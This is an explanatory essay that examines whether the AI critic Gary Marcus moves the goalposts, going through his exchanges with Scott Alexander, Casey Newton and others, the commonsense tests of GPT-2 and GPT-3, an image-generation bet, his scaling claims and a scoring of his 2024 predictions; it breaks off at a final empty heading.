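# The accusation that Gary Marcus always moves the goalposts on AI

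## What Marcus argues and what he is accused of

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur, and one of the best-known critics of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which underlies nearly all of today's prominent AI systems. For most of this decade he has mainly criticized large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. As LLMs improved, more AI researchers, bloggers and journalists accused him of moving the goalposts whenever AI did something he had presented as beyond its abilities. Marcus replies that his goalposts haven't moved since 2019.

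Marcus came to AI from psychology. In his doctoral work with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he asked what a particular kind of error reveals about how well a model represents human thought, as he recalled in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022). He has approached machines' mistakes in the same way ever since. He taught psychology and neural science at New York University, where he is now professor emeritus, and founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. At a seminar the following year, he was already arguing that 80 per cent accuracy may be good enough for advertising but not for medical diagnosis or driverless cars, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017). In May 2023 he testified before a US Senate committee beside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He remains a public figure on AI policy, and in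 September 2026 he was the guest in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

### The thesis

Marcus traces his central claim to an experiment he published in 1998 and to his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. He told Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, that he had trained small neural networks on about the simplest rule there is, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. The networks saw only even numbers, written in binary. Afterwards they could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed systematically on odd ones. An even number in binary always ends in 0 (six is 110), so training never called for a 1 in the last position and never adjusted the connections leading from it. A person who has grasped the rule can easily copy 111, but a network that has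 only fitted the examples has learned nothing that would make it put a 1 at the end.

Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolation, filling in between examples they have seen, and bad at extrapolation, applying a rule beyond those examples. He thinks LLMs have the same weakness on a vastly larger scale. Their training data covers so much that most questions fall close to something in it, and LLMs handle those questions well, but he told Hoffmann that they break down on questions far enough from the data.

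His practical complaints follow from this. He argues that LLMs make absurd mistakes in river-crossing puzzles because they have no explicit representation of a man, a woman or a boat. He also argues that they are prone to hallucinations, false statements presented as fact, because they cannot check their output against known facts. According to *Longtime AI critic Gary Marcus sees a 'Shakespearean tragedy'* (Confino, 2024), Marcus dates his first diagnosis of hallucinations to 2001. As a remedy, he has long advocated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He also wants such systems to build and consult models of the world, which are structured records of what exists, how it behaves and what has changed.

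In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus listed ten concerns and argued that the technique "must be supplemented by other techniques" if researchers are to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, which matters when people bet on it. Marcus does not argue that neural networks are useless or that machines will never match people. He objects to scaling, the practice of improving a model by using more data, more computation and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he declared that "pure scaling", his term for enlarging LLMs without adding other kinds of mechanism, had failed to produce AGI.

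In June 2022 Marcus put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 per cent, and the probability that it will have to include symbol manipulation at 80 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander, then his chief opponent, had put them at 60 and 34 per cent. Neither man claimed certainty, and their estimates differed less than the tone of their quarrel suggests.

### The accusation

That same month, Alexander gave the complaint its classic form by describing a cycle. Somebody releases a new AI that does amazing things. Somebody else, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks take true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, the objectors find slightly harder tasks, and the cycle starts again. In a follow-up, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander also objected to Marcus treating a series of models, each better at reasoning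 than the last, as evidence that models of this kind would never achieve true intelligence.

Also in 2022, Altman posted, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep-learning skeptic." He named nobody, but Marcus assumed the post was about him, according to Confino, who cites a Financial Times profile. The post has become a well-known part of the dispute, but it is a jibe about confidence and makes no checkable claim about moving goalposts.

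Casey Newton, a technology journalist, made a fuller case in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* on 5 December 2024. Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it "fake and sucks" and those who think it real and dangerous. He granted that Marcus does not quite belong to the first camp, but argued that Marcus lends it academic respectability. Newton wrote that such critics are "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers raise the ceiling. As evidence, he said that Marcus had mocked the arithmetic of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the everyday reasoning of its successor, GPT-3, and that by 2023 GPT-4 answered all of Marcus's prompts correctly.

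Marcus replied to Newton by email that the newer models had often seen the exact examples he had published, and still failed on slight variations of them. *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his public reply, distinguished improving on a specific example from no longer making that general class of error, a distinction he has relied on ever since. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written in 2020 that GPT-3 had trouble with causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning, and Marcus now argued that "not one of those areas of weakness has been remotely robustly solved". He also objected that Newton had portrayed him as believing that superintelligence might never arrive and that LLMs would vanish like a fad. His actual view was that AGI would come, though not soon, from hybrid systems that used LLMs as one tool among many.

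Marcus was right on that last point, as his writings from before 2024 show. The exchange was inconclusive on the main point. Newton relied on the published prompts, which a later model could have been trained on. Marcus asserted that the general weaknesses persisted, but gave no score on new questions of the same kind, which would have decided the matter.

A third version of the accusation came in February 2025 from Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI. His *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* goes through Marcus's successive lists of failures and the models that overcame them. It ends with a set of questions that Marcus had put to the free version of ChatGPT only the week before. Todd put the first question to o1, a reasoning model, and found none of the mistakes. A reasoning model is an LLM trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good answers)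 to work through a problem at length before it replies. Marcus's usual answer is hard to apply here, because o1 was already on sale when he wrote the questions and can hardly have trained on them. Strictly, though, Todd showed that Marcus had tested an outdated model, which is a different fault from changing a standard.

Commenters on Todd's post disagreed sharply about Marcus's character. One said Marcus readily admits mistakes when nobody is attacking him. Another had engaged with him three or four times and thought he argued in bad faith every time. A third wrote a parody in which Marcus concedes that AI has solved five of six Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, but insists that the last will need a new approach. Todd himself came to doubt that the post had been a good idea.

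### What would count as moving the goalposts

A critic moves the goalposts by changing the standard for success after a system has met it, as though the original standard had never counted. Marcus accuses AI optimists of a different failing, which is missing a deadline and then naming a later one. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, noted that Musk in 2024 expected AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Nothing met that target, so Musk moved the date, and in August 2026 he promised superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027.

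Marcus's critics use the one phrase for three different acts.

The plainest form of moving the goalposts is replacement, which means setting a new test once AI has passed an old one. This is unfair only if the critic had said that passing the old test would be enough to settle the dispute.

Another is rereading, in which someone keeps the wording of an old claim but changes its meaning afterwards. The usual example is scaling. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* (2024), Marcus insisted that by "diminishing returns" he had always meant smaller gains, not an end to gains. His earlier writing supports this, since in June 2022 he allowed that LLMs had "at least a little bit more headroom". But progress since then has been much more than a little, so although the 2022 wording helps him against the charge that he changed his meaning later, it leaves him open to another version of the accusation.

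Another move is reattribution, which means accepting that AI has succeeded but crediting something other than the method under criticism. In November 2026, two days after the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He then gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Reattribution is fair if the original claim was about LLMs alone, and Marcus reserved the right to it in 2022, when he wrote that if the first AGI turned out to be half LLM and half symbolic system, he could declare a "moral victory" for neurosymbolic AI. In the same essay he complained that the phrase "deep learning based model" was too vague, since it might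 cover a hybrid with deep learning as one mechanism among a dozen. The same complaint could be made about "neurosymbolic". If the term covers any LLM that consults a symbolic tool, hardly any system that a company would actually build could count against him.

### Evidence or finishing line

The general defence of Marcus is that his examples were never goalposts. Pinker made it in an exchange that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, where he denied that finding new blunders in new models would be "just moving the goalposts". He argued that Marcus and Davis were testing the empirical hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does. No science settles such a question with a single permanent benchmark, he said, and researchers need finer instruments as theories compete. He treated whether bigger models will make better AI as a separate engineering question,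 since an aeroplane can outfly a bird without working like one.

Marcus wrote that language models' failures on sentences he and Ernest Davis tested are "evidence (not proof)" that the field should try alternatives. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), he wrote that "The overall goalposts have remained the same" and that they are set out in *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book he and Davis wrote before either had heard of GPT-2. On this view, the test is whether the same general kind of failure recurs, even if models now handle the particular sentences they tested. Marcus argues that LLMs on their own are weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, and says that "if that ever changes, I can retire".

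Pinker's defence suits the scientific question better than the engineering one, and Marcus's public claims are mostly about engineering. It also comes at a price. If failures are evidence for a thesis, successes have to be evidence against it. This is a matter of arithmetic. Write H for the thesis, F for a failed test and S for a passed one:

P(H) = P(H|F) × P(F) + P(H|S) × P(S)

If a model's failure on a test would make a thesis more probable, a pass must make it less probable, because the probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. Marcus himself puts the probability that symbols are needed at 80 per cent. To illustrate with invented numbers, a model without symbols might pass a given test 30 per cent of the time if he is right and 60 per cent if he is wrong. A failure would then raise his 80 per cent to 87.5, and a pass would lower it to about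 67. Four independent passes in a row would lower it to 20. A critic who counts the failures but ignores the passes makes his thesis untestable, because no example can count against it.

Marcus's remark about training data therefore has merit. If a model has seen the published examples, it will pass whether he is right or wrong, so passing is almost no evidence either way. Testing it on new examples of the same kind avoids this problem, and if it passes those too, his defence no longer holds.

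He has also said what would change his mind. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked for tasks at which even a "GPT-10" would do poorly without new ideas, Marcus repeated a promise from the month before. He would post a video admitting that he was wrong if such a model were just like GPT-3, only bigger, and could watch whole films, read whole novels and answer subtle questions about the characters and their motives. The test descends from a "comprehension challenge" he proposed in 2014, so he did not invent it to escape a defeat. The promise's weak point is that it covers only a bigger GPT-3. Companies have since added reinforcement learning, tools and much else, so a model could do everything on the list without obliging Marcus to admit he was wrong.

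Marcus has plainly conceded at least once, so the popular complaint that he "always" moves the goalposts is false as worded. In December 2024 he wrote that he had been wrong about Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word changes whom a pronoun refers to, because AI beat them sooner than he had imagined. Judging how often he has done otherwise requires checking, in each case, whether he fixed a test in advance, whether AI passed it, and whether he then conceded, replaced the test or reinterpreted it.

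## Lists of AI failures that later models overcame, 2020 to 2025

### The questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. GPT-2 could only continue text, so he tested it by typing the start of passages that had an obvious ending. It gave the total as five after "I put two trophies on a table, and then add another", and as 24 after "I have four plates and put one cookie on each". GPT-2 could match Athens or Rome to the right language, so Marcus tried five smaller places, and it got only the Spanish town of Figueres right. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole".

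Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency and its ability to keep to a topic. He treated it as an experiment on an old philosophical question, whether a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, as John Locke held, or needs much innate structure. GPT-2 had almost no built-in knowledge and learned from an enormous amount of text. Marcus judged that the experiment had failed "so far" and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". He set no score for a later model to reach and did not predict that a bigger model would still miscount trophies, but he did count GPT-2's failures as evidence against the whole approach.

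OpenAI described a much bigger model of the same kind, GPT-3, in May 2020. On 22 August, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model's grasp of the world was often badly wrong. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half.

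There was no list of 15 problems that GPT-3 failed, although later accounts, including Todd's, mention one. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published all 157 of their tests. GPT-3 passed 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. The number 15 almost certainly comes from Alexander, who in 2022 reprinted nine of GPT-2's failures and six of GPT-3's. Todd's summary also implies that the GPT-3 list came two years after the GPT-2 essay, but the gap was seven months.

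Marcus and Davis called their own totals "essentially meaningless". OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so they first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of the model, and threw out any that the game answered sensibly. An acquaintance then ran the rest on GPT-3. Marcus and Davis firmly discouraged anyone from using the collection to measure progress, but they used it that way two years later.

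### The retests

In June 2022 Alexander tested the latest version of GPT-3 on both sets of failures and reported the results in *My Bet*. It got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 questions right, depending on how strictly he marked, and he gave it four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 questions. The half mark was for a question about a lawyer with stained trousers who decides to wear a bathing suit to court. GPT-3 now recognized that this was improper but tried to excuse it. Alexander also tried a similar question each time, to check whether OpenAI had corrected Marcus's examples by hand. He concluded that it had not, but gave no scores for these extra questions.

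Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning the whole set, now 80 prompts. The success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent, and the failure rate had fallen from 45 to 40 per cent. They objected that Alexander had retested only the failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. For instance, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 it answered five.

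Their objection was good, because the original GPT-3 had already solved two of the four problems that Alexander counted as clear improvements. Marcus and Davis had run nearly every prompt in 2020 at two settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. GPT-3 solved the table problem at one setting and a problem about stirring lemonade with a cigarette at the other.

The rerun also had a flaw. Its 2020 figure combined results with randomness turned off and on, while its 2022 figure came only from runs with it on. Davis and Marcus's own grades for the first 21 prompts they had run at both settings gave the old GPT-3 14 successes with randomness off and only two with it on. The 2022 version had eight successes with it on. The sample is small, but it suggests that the combined totals hid a real improvement.

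In 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong gave GPT-4 all the questions in Alexander's post, and it answered every one correctly, according to *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*. The user later realized that the post did not include all of Marcus's prompts, so the test does not support Newton's statement that GPT-4 had answered all of them. Commenters suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training. One of them reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another noted that the published pages mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so it would be odd for GPT-4 to have learned the right ones from them.

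Marcus said in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that the new model left him more convinced it was "an off-ramp to AGI". He complained that OpenAI had disclosed so little about the model that nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures.

Marcus had not set a passing mark for these lists, and when later models passed the published questions, he said that the general kind of error mattered. This was consistent with his earlier writing. He had already written in the 2020 essay that GPT-2's trouble went well beyond numbers, and he and Davis had sorted their GPT-3 tests by type of reasoning. A better criticism than moving the goalposts is that he gave the passes so little weight. In June 2022 he acknowledged that GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2, but saw "zero qualitative change".

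### The exchange with Alexander

Alexander noted in *My Bet* that the next model had corrected each failure on Marcus's lists within a year or two, so he expected the same for the flaws of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. He stressed that this did not prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, since engineers could fix every listed fault in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords, and it would still understand nothing. But he argued that none of Marcus's examples had identified the thing that GPT models were supposed to lack.

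Marcus answered the next day. He agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but said the real problem was that the models had no cognitive model of the world, which more training text could hide but not fix. He listed the six areas from the 2020 article (biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs) and asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a model had solved one of them. He also offered to bet that if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, and OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to it, they would find "lots of examples" of failure within a day.

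Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose it. He had predicted only that particular faults would disappear. He also argued that if reasoning improves with each increase in size, the failures of small models are weak evidence about larger ones. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, GPT-3 had about 100 billion, and the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion, by an estimate that he himself called irresponsible. He then tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. One child proves little, but Marcus and Davis had given no human score in either of their tallies, and "lots of failures" is hard to interpret without one.

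In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, because he thought huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. GPT-4 proved that doubt wrong within a year on the 15 questions that Alexander had reprinted.

Marcus then complained that Alexander had him saying the failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end, when he had called them only evidence. He also objected to being shown as a lone crusader when many other researchers shared his doubts. In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander explained that he had used "proves" loosely, to mean evidence so strong that someone asserts the conclusion without qualification, and he changed the word. He then ended the exchange, remarking that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days.

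Marcus was right about the wording, but he did not say how much the later passes should count against his thesis.

### The image bet

Alexander's extrapolation also led to a bet, and people sometimes cite its outcome against Marcus. But Alexander made the bet with Vitor, a commenter on his blog, who thought that getting image generators to follow complicated descriptions might be as hard as building human-level AI.

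Marcus's concern was compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly, so that "horse rides astronaut" does not produce an astronaut on a horse. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tried 14 deliberately difficult prompts, with ten images for each. At least one image met the whole request for five of the prompts, but all ten did so for none of them. In a post from 9 April 2022, preserved on the archive page *Gary Marcus*, he wrote that there would be no AGI without compositionality. He was quoting his own earlier post, "Compositionality *is* the wall", in which he complained that DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw even a red cube and a blue cube.

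Alexander and Vitor agreed on five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

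The best image model available on 1 June 2025 would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the five prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory with Google's Imagen. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers protested, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its own staff mark the pictures. They accepted only the cat. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. Surge tried again in January 2024, and neither of the two models in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* passed. The scores rose as follows:

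| Date | Model | Prompts right | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Alexander announced the result in July 2025 in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. GPT-4o had produced all the winning pictures on its first try.

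Marcus (2022) attacked the premature claim at the time in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, objecting that five prompts were far too few, that ten attempts at each was generous, and that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best. He recommended a larger test called Winoground. For each item, a model must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding plants". None of the models that Winoground's makers tested in 2022 did much better than chance.

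Models have since improved greatly on Winoground. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 69.75, against an estimated 85.5 for people, and 91.38 with a new method that matches each item's pictures and captions as a group. Marcus had described the task as matching two captions to two pictures, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one, though it is partly due to the procedure around the model. Winoground tests whether a model understands pictures, not whether it can draw them. Still, Marcus had named it in advance as a better test than Alexander's, and he had never agreed to the terms of the bet.

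After the bet ended, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won it, but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He said he had thought the bet was stupid from the start, because a company can train a model on any known set of prompts. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He blamed limits built into LLMs and predicted that people would still find such failures easily at the end of 2027, which is still a year away.

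Two weeks earlier, Marcus had reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four times to draw a horse riding an astronaut, one of his own examples, while OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his old prompts. In a comment under Alexander's post, he said AI had solved his harder image challenges "only kinda sorta".

Marcus was right that passing five prompts is not mastery, a word Alexander had used to describe the bet although its terms required much less. But the examples had also become much harder. In 2022 DALL-E 2 failed on a prompt about two coloured cubes. In 2025 Marcus found that GPT-4o could correctly draw a nightclub scene with a scientist holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, but failed on a prompt for five characters with the wrong numbers of limbs, heads and wheels. He had allowed for something like this in 2022, when he wrote that breaking GPT-4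 might take three paragraphs instead of one. But if the prompt may keep getting longer, no system or person could ever pass.

### The free version of ChatGPT

In February 2025 Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of US states with their population, area and median household income, and it left out several states. He asked it to add population density, and then to count the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. He concluded from its mistakes that the excitement about AGI was "the madness of crowds". He was using the free version, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

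When Todd tried o1, which cost $20 a month, it listed all 50 states and handled the density column. He ran the vowel test on the US states instead of the provinces, so it was not an exact repeat, and he acknowledged that some of the figures might still be wrong. He argued that reasoning models do better on such tasks because they can check their own work. Todd later said he and Marcus had discussed the post on Twitter and "smoothed things over a bit".

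Marcus's test was a fair test of the free product, and anyone relying on it for a table of states would want to know that it left some out. But it was poor evidence of how close AI had come to AGI. In 2020, an acquaintance had to run his and Davis's questions because OpenAI would not give them access, but by 2025 he could have checked o1 himself for $20.

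## Claims about scaling and the scoring of his yearly predictions, 2022 to 2026

### What the "wall" essay claimed

The charge that Marcus reinterprets his old claims rests mainly on one essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which the science magazine Nautilus published on 10 March 2022. Marcus later recalled in Fortune that Altman, Musk and Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, ridiculed it. LeCun replied that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either.

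Much of the essay is about reliability. Marcus repeated his earlier warning that deep learning works best when rough results will do, and is much less suitable where a single error can kill. His example was a Tesla in self-driving mode that encountered a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car didn't recognize the person or the sign because the scene was too different from its training data, and the driver had to take over. None of this implies anything about how quickly models would improve.

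Marcus also questioned the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020, which describe how a language model gets steadily better at predicting text with more data, parameters and computation. He objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that the laws were only observations that "might not hold forever". He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing research in which models even larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

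Marcus claimed in the essay that deep learning was unreliable, that the scaling laws might stop holding one day, and that this might already have begun. He hedged the last claim with "may" and "perhaps", but the title has no hedge, and most people who argue about the essay focus on its title.

### From "scaling" to "pure scaling"

Marcus stood by the essay in 2024, writing in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns". By February 2025 he was summarizing it more narrowly. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus (2025) defined pure scaling as "adding more data and more parameters" and said that for nearly three years he had predicted it "would eventually run out".

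"Eventually" fairly summarizes "might not hold forever", but it omits "already". Six days later, in Fortune, Marcus reprinted two paragraphs that he called central to the 2022 essay. He left out the next paragraph, where he had suggested that scaling might already have reached its limits. In a 2025 New York Times essay, *How to Rethink A.I.*, he wrote that "Scaling worked for a while" but had started to fail over the previous year. If that is right, scaling was still working in March 2022.

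The blog post *Gary the Bear Doubles Down* mocks the later wording as "cope" and notes that Google announced PaLM, a language model that astonished the post's author, only a month after the essay appeared. The post also acknowledges that AI may still hit the wall, in which case Marcus "will have the last laugh".

Marcus was right about the next big model. Many people expected OpenAI's Orion project to become GPT-5, but the company released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Marcus had predicted a "nothing burger", and he noted afterwards that the model still hallucinated and made stupid errors, and that one respected forecaster now expected AGI later than before. GPT-4.5 was the closest thing to a public test of simply making an LLM bigger, and the result disappointed even people who liked it.

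Reasoning models complicated the argument because they improved in a different way. Marcus agreed in Fortune that giving a model more computing time to work out its answer was "the next big thing" and would help for a while. He predicted that the gains would come mostly in mathematics and coding, because companies can generate huge amounts of verified training data in those fields, and he doubted that they would carry over to the open-ended real world.

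He was less careful about GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. In February he had written that OpenAI would no longer rely on pure scaling and would be "throwing the kitchen sink" at GPT-5, including reasoning and probably a lot of synthetic data. In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, he argued that the model's disappointing performance should make it "enormously clear" that pure scaling was not the path to AGI. By his own account, though, GPT-5 was not a test of pure scaling. If its failures counted against anything, they counted against the whole family of methods, including reasoning models.

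In the same essay he defined hitting a wall as "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." By that definition, deep learning could improve enormously for decades and still be hitting a wall, as long as one important problem stayed unsolved. Few readers of the 2022 title can have understood it that way.

### Both readings against the evidence of late 2026

After GPT-5's release, opinion favoured Marcus. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in the New Yorker that the views of critics like Marcus now seemed "increasingly moderate", and Marcus quoted the article in *OpenAI's Waterloo?*. Newport also thought that improvements made after a model's main training weren't strengthening models as thoroughly as scaling once had.

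METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out the length of task a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR study of progress at Anthropic earlier that month found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with no sign of strong diminishing returns.

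Marcus could reply that "diminishing returns" means less improvement for each unit of effort, and that companies now spend vastly more. But Kaplan, whose scaling laws he criticized in 2022 and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published figures that weaken this reply. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms had driven recent growth in capabilities more than extra computation had. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than ten times what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2023. So the "wall" essay was wrong if it is read as a claim about progress in deep learning.

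Kaplan's statement supports the narrow reading much better. If most of the gains came from algorithms, they didn't come from adding data and parameters alone, and Marcus was right that the optimists' slogan "scale is all you need" left something out. But better recipes for training a neural network are still deep learning, not the hybrid systems that Marcus recommended as the way past the wall. And a company that finds a more efficient way to improve its models has not shown that scaling had stopped working. Kaplan still describes computation as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also published Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Marcus's old objection that predicting text isn't comprehension applies to this measure too, but the loss has kept improving and hasn't leveled off.

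Marcus's point about reliability has held up best. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of tasks that take a person 14.5 hours, which is METR's headline measure, but that it reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about an hour. Models also do worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Marcus's forecast that reasoning models would gain most where a computer can check the answer, though METR found improvement on the harder-to-score tasks as well.

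### The seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024, Marcus tweeted seven short predictions for the year. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He later described the score as seven out of seven and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka turned each prediction into its opposite and asked which version fitted the year better. In these predictions, a "moat" is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors.

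| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's verdict | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | More than 20, from over ten companies | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | False, because of reasoning models | 0 |
| Price wars | True enough | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | Ambiguous, leaning towards true | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Clearly true | 1 |
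| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Extremely false | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | False, since Nvidia made a fortune and there were fewer big players | 0.1 |
| Total | | 3.25 |

Habryka thought four out of seven would also be reasonable, but five would be "seriously stretching things". Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and "redolent of motivated reasoning". The zero for the second prediction annoyed him most. He said that almost everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, that he had taken a risk by saying otherwise, and that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick, which nobody met.

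In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 appearing before 2025 at 76 per cent, so Marcus went against the market and was right. But his main clause was "no massive advance", with GPT-5 only in brackets, and Habryka considered reasoning models the biggest advance since the transformer, the network design on which LLMs are built. The research group Epoch AI later found that several measures of AI capability had clearly accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that the speed-up might be limited to areas like programming and mathematics.

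One reader pointed out that it would be odd for the truth of the prediction to depend on what OpenAI called its products. Marcus gave the best evidence for that objection a few months later, when GPT-5 arrived and he admitted that his worst mistake had been to assume OpenAI would save the name for something remarkable. A company can give any model the name it likes, so the name is a poor test. Half a mark seems about right, and Habryka himself accepted that someone could reasonably give 0.2.

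Habryka and Marcus interpreted the prediction of "modest lasting corporate adoption" differently. Habryka took it to mean that adoption would be both modest and lasting. He objected that every corporation was trying to put AI into its products, faster than with almost any earlier technology. Marcus replied that many companies had tried AI, but that "proofs of concept are not adoption" and companies had reported disappointing returns in surveys. He took the phrase to mean that the adoption that lasted would be modest. Habryka granted that this reading gave Marcus a better case, but still thought the case weak.

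Nobody could have settled the matter at the end of 2024, because it takes time to see what lasts. Later figures are mixed. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies tried AI and dropped it. Yet people used AI for only 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the share was presumably lower a year earlier. Both figures come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

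Marcus had the stronger argument about profits. He was clearly referring to companies that make models, not the company that sells them chips, and a reader who rejected two of his other objections agreed with him on this one. Full marks for profits and half marks for the two disputed predictions would bring the total to 5.15, which is respectable for predictions made in a tweet but well short of seven.

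### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

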